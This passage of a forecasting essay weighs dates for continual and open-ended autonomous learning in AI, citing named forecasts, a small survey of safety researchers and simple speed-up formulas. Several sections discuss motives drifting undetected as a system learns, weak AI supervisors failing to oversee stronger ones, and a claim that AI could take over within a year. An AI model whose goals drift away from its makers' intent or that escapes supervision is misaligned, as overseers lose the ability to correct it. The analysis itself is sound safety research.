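| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person | 50% by 2032 | December 2025: perhaps 5 to 10 more years |
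| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same | 50% by end of 2028 | No new date for this event, but earlier dates for related ones |
| Lambert | August 2025 | Models' grasp of context begins to seem magical | Within 18 months | None known |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that can work like employees | About a decade | None known |
| Khoja | October 2025 | A released model scores above 95 on the AGI scale | 50% by end of 2028, 80% by end of 2030 | Same dates, with more confidence |
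| Patel | December 2025 | Laboratories release something they call continual learning | Probably in 2026 | None known |
| Douglas | December 2025 | A satisfying solution to continual learning | Probably in 2026 | None known |
| Amodei | Early 2026 | Anthropic solves continual learning | Good chance within one or two years | None known |
| Mowshowitz | February 2026 | It becomes clear that skills and context are good enough | Within the year | None known |

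Some of these forecasts are more compatible than their dates make them seem. In December 2025, Patel himself expected an early version in 2026 and human-level learning perhaps five to ten years later, so Douglas could be right about when a satisfying product will arrive and Patel about when AI will learn like a human.

Kokotajlo's related forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In June 2025 he expected AI to surpass human programmers in early 2028. By the end of the year, his median was late 2029 for a similar milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that he had since moved that median to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than he expected. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance in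 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Such an AI would have to learn a video editor's job or do it equally well without learning it, so this is not quite a forecast of continual learning. Still, it would be odd to accept this forecast and expect Patel's milestone in 2032.

### Which forecasts can already be judged

Douglas's forecast has less than four weeks left. The leading laboratories still release models with fixed weights, so he is very likely to be wrong if a solution requires updating the weights during use. If notes count, he and Mowshowitz have a reasonable argument. The newest models benefit a good deal from taking notes over ten games, and Patel's own team uses an agent with a file of preferences. But nobody has shown an agent improving at one job for six months as an employee would, and a third party can't check whether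 a solution is "satisfying".

Patel's expectation that laboratories would release something called "continual learning" also looks likely to be narrowly wrong. Cursor described its five-hour cycle as real-time reinforcement learning, and in August *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still described continual learning as not yet working.

The AI 2027 forecast isn't due yet. Cursor reached the forecast's update frequency almost a year early, but with nothing like the scenario's consequences. Update frequency doesn't measure how much a system learns. The scenario concerns a model that a company uses internally, so outsiders may not know whether it has come true when the forecast comes due.

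Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to about 75 per cent in July 2026. In the scenario, daily weight updates arrive in January 2027, 21 months after its publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the updates to around December 2027. At 75 per cent, they become 28, which moves the updates to August 2027. This adjustment is rough, because weight updates may not follow the same schedule as benchmark scores and revenue.

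The remaining forecasts have not yet reached their deadlines. Lambert's deadline is February 2027, though people could argue indefinitely about whether a model's grasp of context seems magical.

### A small survey of safety researchers

A series of essays on continual learning surveyed AI safety researchers in 2026. Ten replied, and one asked not to have their answers presented. The other nine were two doctoral students, an undergraduate on a research fellowship, a staff member at the evaluation group METR, another at Redwood Research, and four people who stayed anonymous. None of the five named respondents worked at a company that trains leading models.

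Five of the seven who answered put the chance of widespread continual learners within three years below 50 per cent, and three of those five put it below 30 per cent. Four of six put the chance that the first transformative AI would be a continual learner above 50 per cent. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that could do most of the world's full-time jobs, or work that earns over half of all wages. These respondents therefore tended to think that continual learning was not close but would probably come by the time AI transformed the economy.

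Even the majorities are fragile because so few people answered. If one of the five doubters had answered differently, the split would have been four to three instead of five to two. The writers did not choose respondents at random, every question was optional, and they described the survey as fairly low-effort. They also reworded their definition afterwards, although they say its substance stayed much the same. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart.

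The comments are more useful than the percentages because they explain some of that spread. One respondent gave 40 per cent for widespread continual learners but would have given about 65 for working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security. Another expected them to take 10 to 15 years. A third thought the definition too loose to forecast, and two people read it as requiring changes to the weights. Another suggested that the laboratories might be much closer than the question assumed, because agents inside them may already share a lot through code and skill files. Like Ball and Byrnes, the respondents disagreed partly about the future and partly about whether notes count as continual learning.

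Respondents also addressed Byrnes's concern that a system's motives may change as it learns. Eight of nine expected continual learners built on language models to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to make the goals of early transformative systems drift significantly. One respondent compared predicting such a system's motives to predicting human cultural evolution. The survey suggests that these researchers had no settled view, but it is poor evidence about when anything will happen.

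### Whether past errors justify earlier dates

Recent progress gives some reason to think the later dates are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) expected the least progress. AI experts came closer but also expected too little, and those who expected too much were mostly company leaders.

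The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. In October 2026 he wrote that AI seemed to have solved one of the listed problems, Navier–Stokes, the month before. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also on the list, followed in November, about 28 years before the survey's median date.

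Todd was also too cautious about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32 per cent at the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. Models reached 94 per cent by September 2026, so progress he expected to take more than four years took about one. If Patel's forecast were too cautious by the same proportion, AI would learn any white-collar job as well as a person by early 2027, but very little that agents have done at work so far makes that likely.

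Developers could score FrontierMath answers automatically, but nobody has a similar score for Patel's milestone, which involves six months in an office and may need a method that doesn't exist yet. Forecasts about the economy also held up much better than forecasts about tests. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. If AI could learn any office job, the effect would presumably start to appear in employment figures.

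AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows a similar pattern. The site selects the most prominent public predictions and had settled five of them by August. The one success was the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90 per cent of code, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that agents would join the workforce that year. Five hand-picked predictions prove very little, and Amodei disputes the verdict on code. But three of the four failures, like Patel's forecast, were about AI doing people's jobs.

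Many of the errors Todd lists also had a common cause. In early 2025 forecasters could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. It did, so those who had assumed slower progress were wrong on many measures. A forecaster who now assumes the faster trend has already corrected for these errors and shouldn't correct for them again.

Even so, some people who corrected for it still expected progress to be too slow. In January, Cotra predicted how long a software task models would be able to finish half the time by the end of the year, measured by the time an expert would need. The older trend pointed to a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 to allow for faster progress, but by early March considered even that much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, although the uncertainty ran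 from 5 to 66. A few months later, Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), revisited a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, and reported that it was harder to settle than expected. In November, METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic was also higher than Lifland and colleagues had expected. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4 per cent.

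These errors are a good reason to expect models to improve quickly at the parts of continual learning that developers can score, such as learning an unfamiliar game from notes. They justify a smaller shift towards earlier dates for learning a whole job, because no measured trend connects today's agents to Patel's imaginary editor.

The correction for the most optimistic forecasts goes the other way, toward later dates. Todd found that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to 18 months. Multiplying the time that Douglas's and Amodei's forecasts allow by the same factor of one to three gives the end of 2026 to the end of 2028 for Douglas, and early 2027 to early 2032 for Amodei. Todd's rule is based on a short period and on forecasts about other abilities, and Douglas is a researcher rather than a company leader. Still, this fairly mild correction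 is enough to move the Anthropic forecasts to Kokotajlo's date and, at the late end of the range, to Patel's.

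## When open-ended autonomous learning might arrive

The forecasts in the last section are for products, employees and automated programmers. None gives a date for the transition to autonomous learning, or for when that transition might make an AI's motives go wrong. Estimating those dates requires adding further steps, each of which could take years or no time at all.

### Four events that need separate dates

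People often talk about four possible events as if they were one. An AI system might keep some of what it learns while in use. It might learn a job as well as a person does. It might learn open-endedly even in subjects where nothing outside it can check its ideas, which is the hard part of the autonomous-learning transition. And that open-ended learning might change its motives until they no longer match what its makers intended.

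AI systems have already done some lasting learning during use, if notes count as learning. Agents reread their memory files, and Cursor retrained Composer every few hours. Neither development is much help in predicting when an agent would match Patel's editors.

Learning a job is also different from open-ended learning. In a job, a boss and customers choose the tasks and complain about bad results. An agent could learn every office job from them and still stop improving without them. Open-ended learning could even arrive first, since a system might develop a new branch of mathematics in a sealed data centre without ever learning what Patel's audience likes. Byrnes expects a system capable of open-ended learning to be able to learn jobs too. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he describes general intelligence as the ability to figure out how to do something you don't already know how to do,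 and a system with that ability could presumably figure out video editing.

Byrnes fears that an open-ended learner's new ideas may change its motives. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he adds that its makers may not notice because the changes come from inside the system. A weaker, trusted AI would struggle to supervise it. If the stronger system has spent six months planning a company, the supervisor can't judge one decision without learning most of what went into the plan, and that knowledge might change the supervisor's motives too.

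But reward also keeps correcting an agent as it learns. Byrnes thinks this deals with most errors, except irreversible actions and options the agent deliberately avoids. An open-ended learner's motives might therefore drift within weeks or stay stable for years.

An AI could also have bad motives without open-ended learning. Byrnes already worries that reinforcement learning is eroding the good behaviour that language models picked up by imitating people. Paul Christiano, a longtime alignment researcher, said in November 2026 that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). His estimate is for takeover itself, which need not depend on any particular kind of learning.

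### Better notes and more frequent training

Companies could reach open-ended learning by continuing what they already do. Agents would write better notes, developers would update weights more often, and each version would judge its own work a little better than the last. AI 2027 describes roughly this path.

This route would give the most warning, because companies would sell most of the steps. Customers would see agents remember a project, then learn a job, then begin to suggest their own projects. The recent gains at Earthborne Rangers show that part of this progress can happen within months. But nobody knows whether this route leads to open-ended autonomous learning. In ByteDance's experiments, learning flattened out within twelve hours, and Tablan's banking notes hardly helped with new tasks.

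The warning might also be hard to use. If judgement improved gradually, it would not be obvious when the agents stopped needing people to select their ideas. Researchers already disagree about whether notes count as learning, and they could disagree throughout the transition about whether it had started.

### One breakthrough added to language models

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks continual learning may be a problem that looks fundamental until someone "discovers a magic trick". His example, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is reinforcement learning on a model's written reasoning, the method behind OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1.

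Patel used the same example to argue for patience, noting that two years passed between GPT-4 and o1 even though the method looks simple in hindsight. Mowshowitz replied that most of this time was spent coming up with the idea and committing to it. He estimates that it took about four months to turn an idea known to work into a full system. If continual learning follows the same pattern, its date is very hard to predict, but the last stage will be short. Employees might get a few months' warning, while outsiders might get none before the release because companies no longer publish their best ideas.

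A technique that gave models lasting memory would not necessarily give them judgement. The agent would still have to decide which lessons were true, and the method behind o1 worked first on problems where a program could check the answer. Such a technique could therefore produce Patel's ideal employee quite suddenly, with open-ended learning arriving later.

### A different kind of system

Byrnes expects the transition to come from something other than a language model. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he describes the human cortex, the outer part of the brain, as more or less one learning algorithm repeated in about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building the whole brain fit in the genome, and humans invented farming, computers and rocket ships without any change to that design. He concludes that a fairly simple and far more powerful way of learning exists, and that researchers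 haven't found it yet.

In June 2025 he guessed that human-level AI was "probably 5–25 years" away, which means between 2030 and 2050, and added that nobody really knows. He thinks that once the new kind of system did anything impressive, it would need at most about 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in essentially every subject. By his account, AI 2027 assumes millions of person-years for the same transition. He expects the transition to take at most two years of calendar time, and possibly less than a week.

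His reason is that language models get a head start by imitating people but then have trouble going beyond what people know. A system that learns from scratch has to work its way up to human level, as AlphaZero did at chess, but the same method should then take it further. Developers could also make it larger, run it faster and copy it.

One objection, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that developers would use speed and copying early on to make up for the system's remaining weaknesses, so its rise would be gradual. Byrnes answers that something would have to hold the system back for years while still allowing it to be impressive, and that he can't think what this would be. That reply is rather weak, since nobody has built such a system and it may face obstacles nobody has thought of.

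This route would give the least warning. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system in a couple of weeks. He doubts there would be any product before superintelligence, because the developers would have little need for customers' money and would rather improve the system than sell it. Governments would learn little from watching large data centres, because tens of thousands of groups could afford the equipment. A careful developer with a secret method and a long lead might slow things down, but only by months.

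Byrnes offers these numbers as guesses, based mostly on his opinions about how the brain works. He has not changed the dates in his summary, and in a note added in July 2026 he defends the small research estimate. Some people believe that language models improved through a long series of algorithmic advances, and expect any new kind of AI to need a similar series. Byrnes replies that this account is somewhat misleading, and that any truth in it depends on language models needing a lot of data and computing power, which his brain-like system would not need.

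### Kokotajlo's argument from automated research

AI systems might also discover the missing method themselves. Kokotajlo cited this possibility to explain why he expected an advance in 2028 that Patel placed in 2032. He expected AI to surpass human programmers in early 2028, which would speed up research. AI would then take over the rest of the research, progress would speed up again, and the advance would arrive "later that same year".

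How much would research have to speed up? Suppose that the superhuman programmers arrive at the start of 2028, and that at the ordinary pace the advance would come at the end of 2032. That leaves five years of research. If AI makes the work $s$ times as fast on average, the advance arrives at

$$T = 2028 + \frac{5}{s}$$

where 2028 stands for the start of that year. Kokotajlo's date requires an average speed-up of five. A speed-up of two gives the middle of 2030, so even a modest effect moves Patel's date by more than two years. Patel may have already allowed for some help from AI, however, in which case this calculation counts it twice.

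The speed-up seems to have begun early. Lifland and colleagues report METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

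Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027 there will be an AI researcher so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose it. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods rely on the same METR report, so they are not independent, and the group's forecasts also depend on impressions. In April, for example, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that he had cut the task length he required an automated programmer to handle from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive.

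The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance explains the speed-up. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, he points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to help much. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had begun to train models to reason. Anthropic's progress doubled about a year later, and may have done so for the same reason. If he is right, each company has had one jump, and there is no reason to expect a series of them.

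Even if AI did cause the speed-up, a lack of computing power for experiments could limit it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, observes that Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in its training compute. This is evidence against the view that extra researchers are nearly useless without extra chips, but it is consistent with his own view that a shortage of chips might limit progress to several times today's pace. He calls an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence, "far from inevitable". Kokotajlo's original argument doesn't need an explosion, because it would hold even if progress were limited to five times the ordinary pace.

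Byrnes makes a different objection, that language models would not find the new method themselves. He expected them to remain research tools like PyTorch, a software library. As evidence that a simple idea can stay hidden despite a large reward, he noted that nobody had yet proved the Riemann hypothesis. Seventeen months later, Claude and Alpöge proved it. A model that contributed that much to a proof is more than a software library, and his example is now evidence against his view. He could still answer that Lean checked every step of the proof, and that a new theory of learning has no such checker. But researchers can often test a learning algorithm on a small network in an afternoon, which makes this one of the easier kinds of invention to automate.

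### The jump in OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI published some evidence about the pace of research on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, then over $N$ tokens the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

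A perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI also calls this number log-perplexity because $e^L$ is the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times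 as fast.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the new rate, OpenAI would reach that range roughly five or six months after the model that scored 0.76. He also thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. At first sight, this matches exactly what Kokotajlo predicted.

The fast decline in loss may have a more mundane explanation. In a comment in *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw recalls that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed a fault, applied a backlog of existing ideas, and used computing power that it previously couldn't. The timing fits well. If this is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly again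 as the backlog runs out, whereas Kokotajlo's argument implies that the fast decline will continue or steepen. The two explanations should be fairly easy to tell apart by late 2027.

Broader measures of ability do not show the same jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that two capability indices stayed on their earlier trends. METR hypothesizes that the gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

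Loss also leaves out a lot of progress. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) compares open-weight models whose base versions predicted text equally well. The newer ones scored higher on a broad capability index, and the scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall, so about half of the recent progress in open models seems to have come from something other than better prediction.

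The main problem with using the record to predict when continual learning will arrive is that OpenAI measures loss on a model whose weights don't change. A model with a loss of 0.68 could still retain nothing from a day's work, just like GPT-3.5. The record is some evidence that research at OpenAI has become faster, which is one premise of Kokotajlo's argument, but it doesn't show how much research continual learning still needs.

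### What faster research cannot hurry

Some of the remaining work may take time because it depends on real-world experience. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his interviewer discuss products such as self-driving cars, which have to operate in real conditions before they can learn from their failures. Developers have to wait for this data, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

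Waiting limits the benefit of automated research in a predictable way. Suppose that $w$ of the five years in the earlier calculation consist of trials that can't go any faster, such as watching whether an agent improves over six months with real customers. The date becomes

$$T = 2028 + \frac{5 - w}{s} + w$$

If research speeds up fivefold but two years of waiting cannot be shortened, the advance arrives in the second half of 2030 rather than at the end of 2028. Even with infinitely fast research, it would not arrive before 2030.

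How long a system must wait for feedback depends on what it has to learn. Patel argued in 2025 that progress would slow as tasks grew longer, because an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. Mowshowitz replied that tasks such as preparing a tax return consist of many small steps, which a person or another AI can check separately. This approach works for tax returns but much less well for video editing, because an editor's choices can be judged only after an audience has seen the result.

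Slow feedback is therefore a good reason to expect learning a whole job to take a while, but a weaker reason to expect open-ended learning to arrive late. Byrnes thinks judgement matters more than measurement, and he says he often finds what he needs for his own neuroscience in old papers that nobody has analysed properly. A system with excellent judgement could make a lot of progress with existing data, but its developers would find it harder to tell whether its judgement was excellent. They could check a new theorem overnight, but they might need years to learn whether its ideas about military strategy or economics were good.

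### Nine dates from two assumptions

A simple table shows how much the estimated arrival date depends on the forecast it starts from and the lag added to it. The rows use three forecasts. Douglas forecasts a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026, while Kokotajlo and Patel give even odds of AI that learns any office job by 2028 and 2032, respectively. The columns add an assumed lag before open-ended learning. No data support any of the lags.

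| Date of continual learning | No lag | Two-year lag | Five-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
| 2028 | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |
| 2032 | 2032 | 2034 | 2037 |

The estimates range from this month to 2037. Changing the starting date moves the estimate by six years and changing the lag moves it by five, so the starting date matters slightly more. That order would reverse if the longest lag were seven years.

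The starting dates also describe different events, so they shouldn't all have the same lag. Douglas might be right about 2026 if good notes count as a solution, but a system with good notes would still be far from open-ended learning, so a lag of zero is implausible. A system that could learn any office job as well as a person would already have much of the judgement that open-ended learning requires, so a five-year lag after 2028 or 2032 looks too long. Without those three combinations, the dates run from 2028 to 2034. Most of the remaining spread comes from the starting date, and much of that comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

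Automated research would narrow the range further, mainly by bringing the later dates forward. If research ran twice as fast from the start of 2027 and never had to wait for real-world events, a forecast of early 2034 would become mid-2030, and a forecast of early 2028 would become mid-2027. The second change is probably a mistake, because Kokotajlo's 2028 forecast already assumes that AI will speed up research. According to Mowshowitz, Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier forecast of 2032 for an AI that can learn to edit video.

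Anyone who agrees with Lifland and colleagues that AI may well automate all white-collar work before 2028 should expect open-ended autonomous learning even earlier, because an AI doing all that work could hardly depend on people to tell it which ideas were good.

Byrnes's range, 2030 to 2050, does not fit in the table because his new kind of system would not have to follow from progress in language models. Products could keep getting better at remembering their users without affecting when his system arrives. The last 13 years of his range fall after the latest date in the table.

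### Whether a missing ability means a distant danger

In December 2025, Patel argued that laboratories would not be teaching models one skill at a time if they were close to a humanlike learner. Even if he is right, the fact that models can't learn on the job doesn't show that the danger is many years away.

Inferring from the limits of current agents that open-ended learning is far off would be reasonable if gradual improvement were the only route. Agents that can't yet reliably apply lessons from one banking task to another are probably not about to found new sciences. But the inference is weak for routes that depend on an undiscovered method, because the method is just as absent ten weeks before its discovery as ten years before. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, had been open for 167 years when Claude attempted it and failed in August 2026, and it was proved three months later.

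Byrnes concedes that technologies with enormous profit potential rarely make sudden leaps that someone could have made years earlier, and he struggles to find better examples than wheels on suitcases. This is a fair reason to think a sudden breakthrough unlikely in any particular year, but the possibility still deserves attention, particularly as AI systems begin to help with the research.

The argument also assumes that AI won't be dangerous until it can learn continually. Amodei thinks frozen models could create serious security risks, and Christiano's warning is about the next year. The absence of continual learning is therefore better evidence about one kind of danger than about danger in general.

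### Whether the transition has already begun

The opposite suspicion is that open-ended learning has already started inside a laboratory and outsiders haven't noticed. This idea dates back to at least January 2025, when Byrnes mentioned, and did not rule out, a suggestion by the writer Gwern Branwen that OpenAI's unreleased models might already be starting to generate ideas, select them and build on them.

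The suspicion is more plausible now. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI systems are doing much of the work of building their successors, and the results accumulate in code, notes and new models. A company in this position resembles an open-ended learner, but so does every research laboratory, so the question is whether the AI systems could continue the work without people.

The public evidence suggests that they could not. In Patel's September discussion, Schulman still blamed models' weak judgement for holding research back. A doubling of progress is about what very good assistants might produce. The most spectacular discoveries came in mathematics, where Lean checked the proofs and, for the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician chose the direction.

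A laboratory could run the experiment that Byrnes's argument leaves open by having its agents build on their own ideas for months in a subject where no program can check their work. Testing the results once would not be enough, because a system that keeps learning may fail to understand something on the day of the test and work it out a week later.

Even this experiment would cover only systems that a laboratory already takes seriously. If Byrnes is right about a different kind of system, its early versions would look like unimpressive research demonstrations, and nobody would think to test them.
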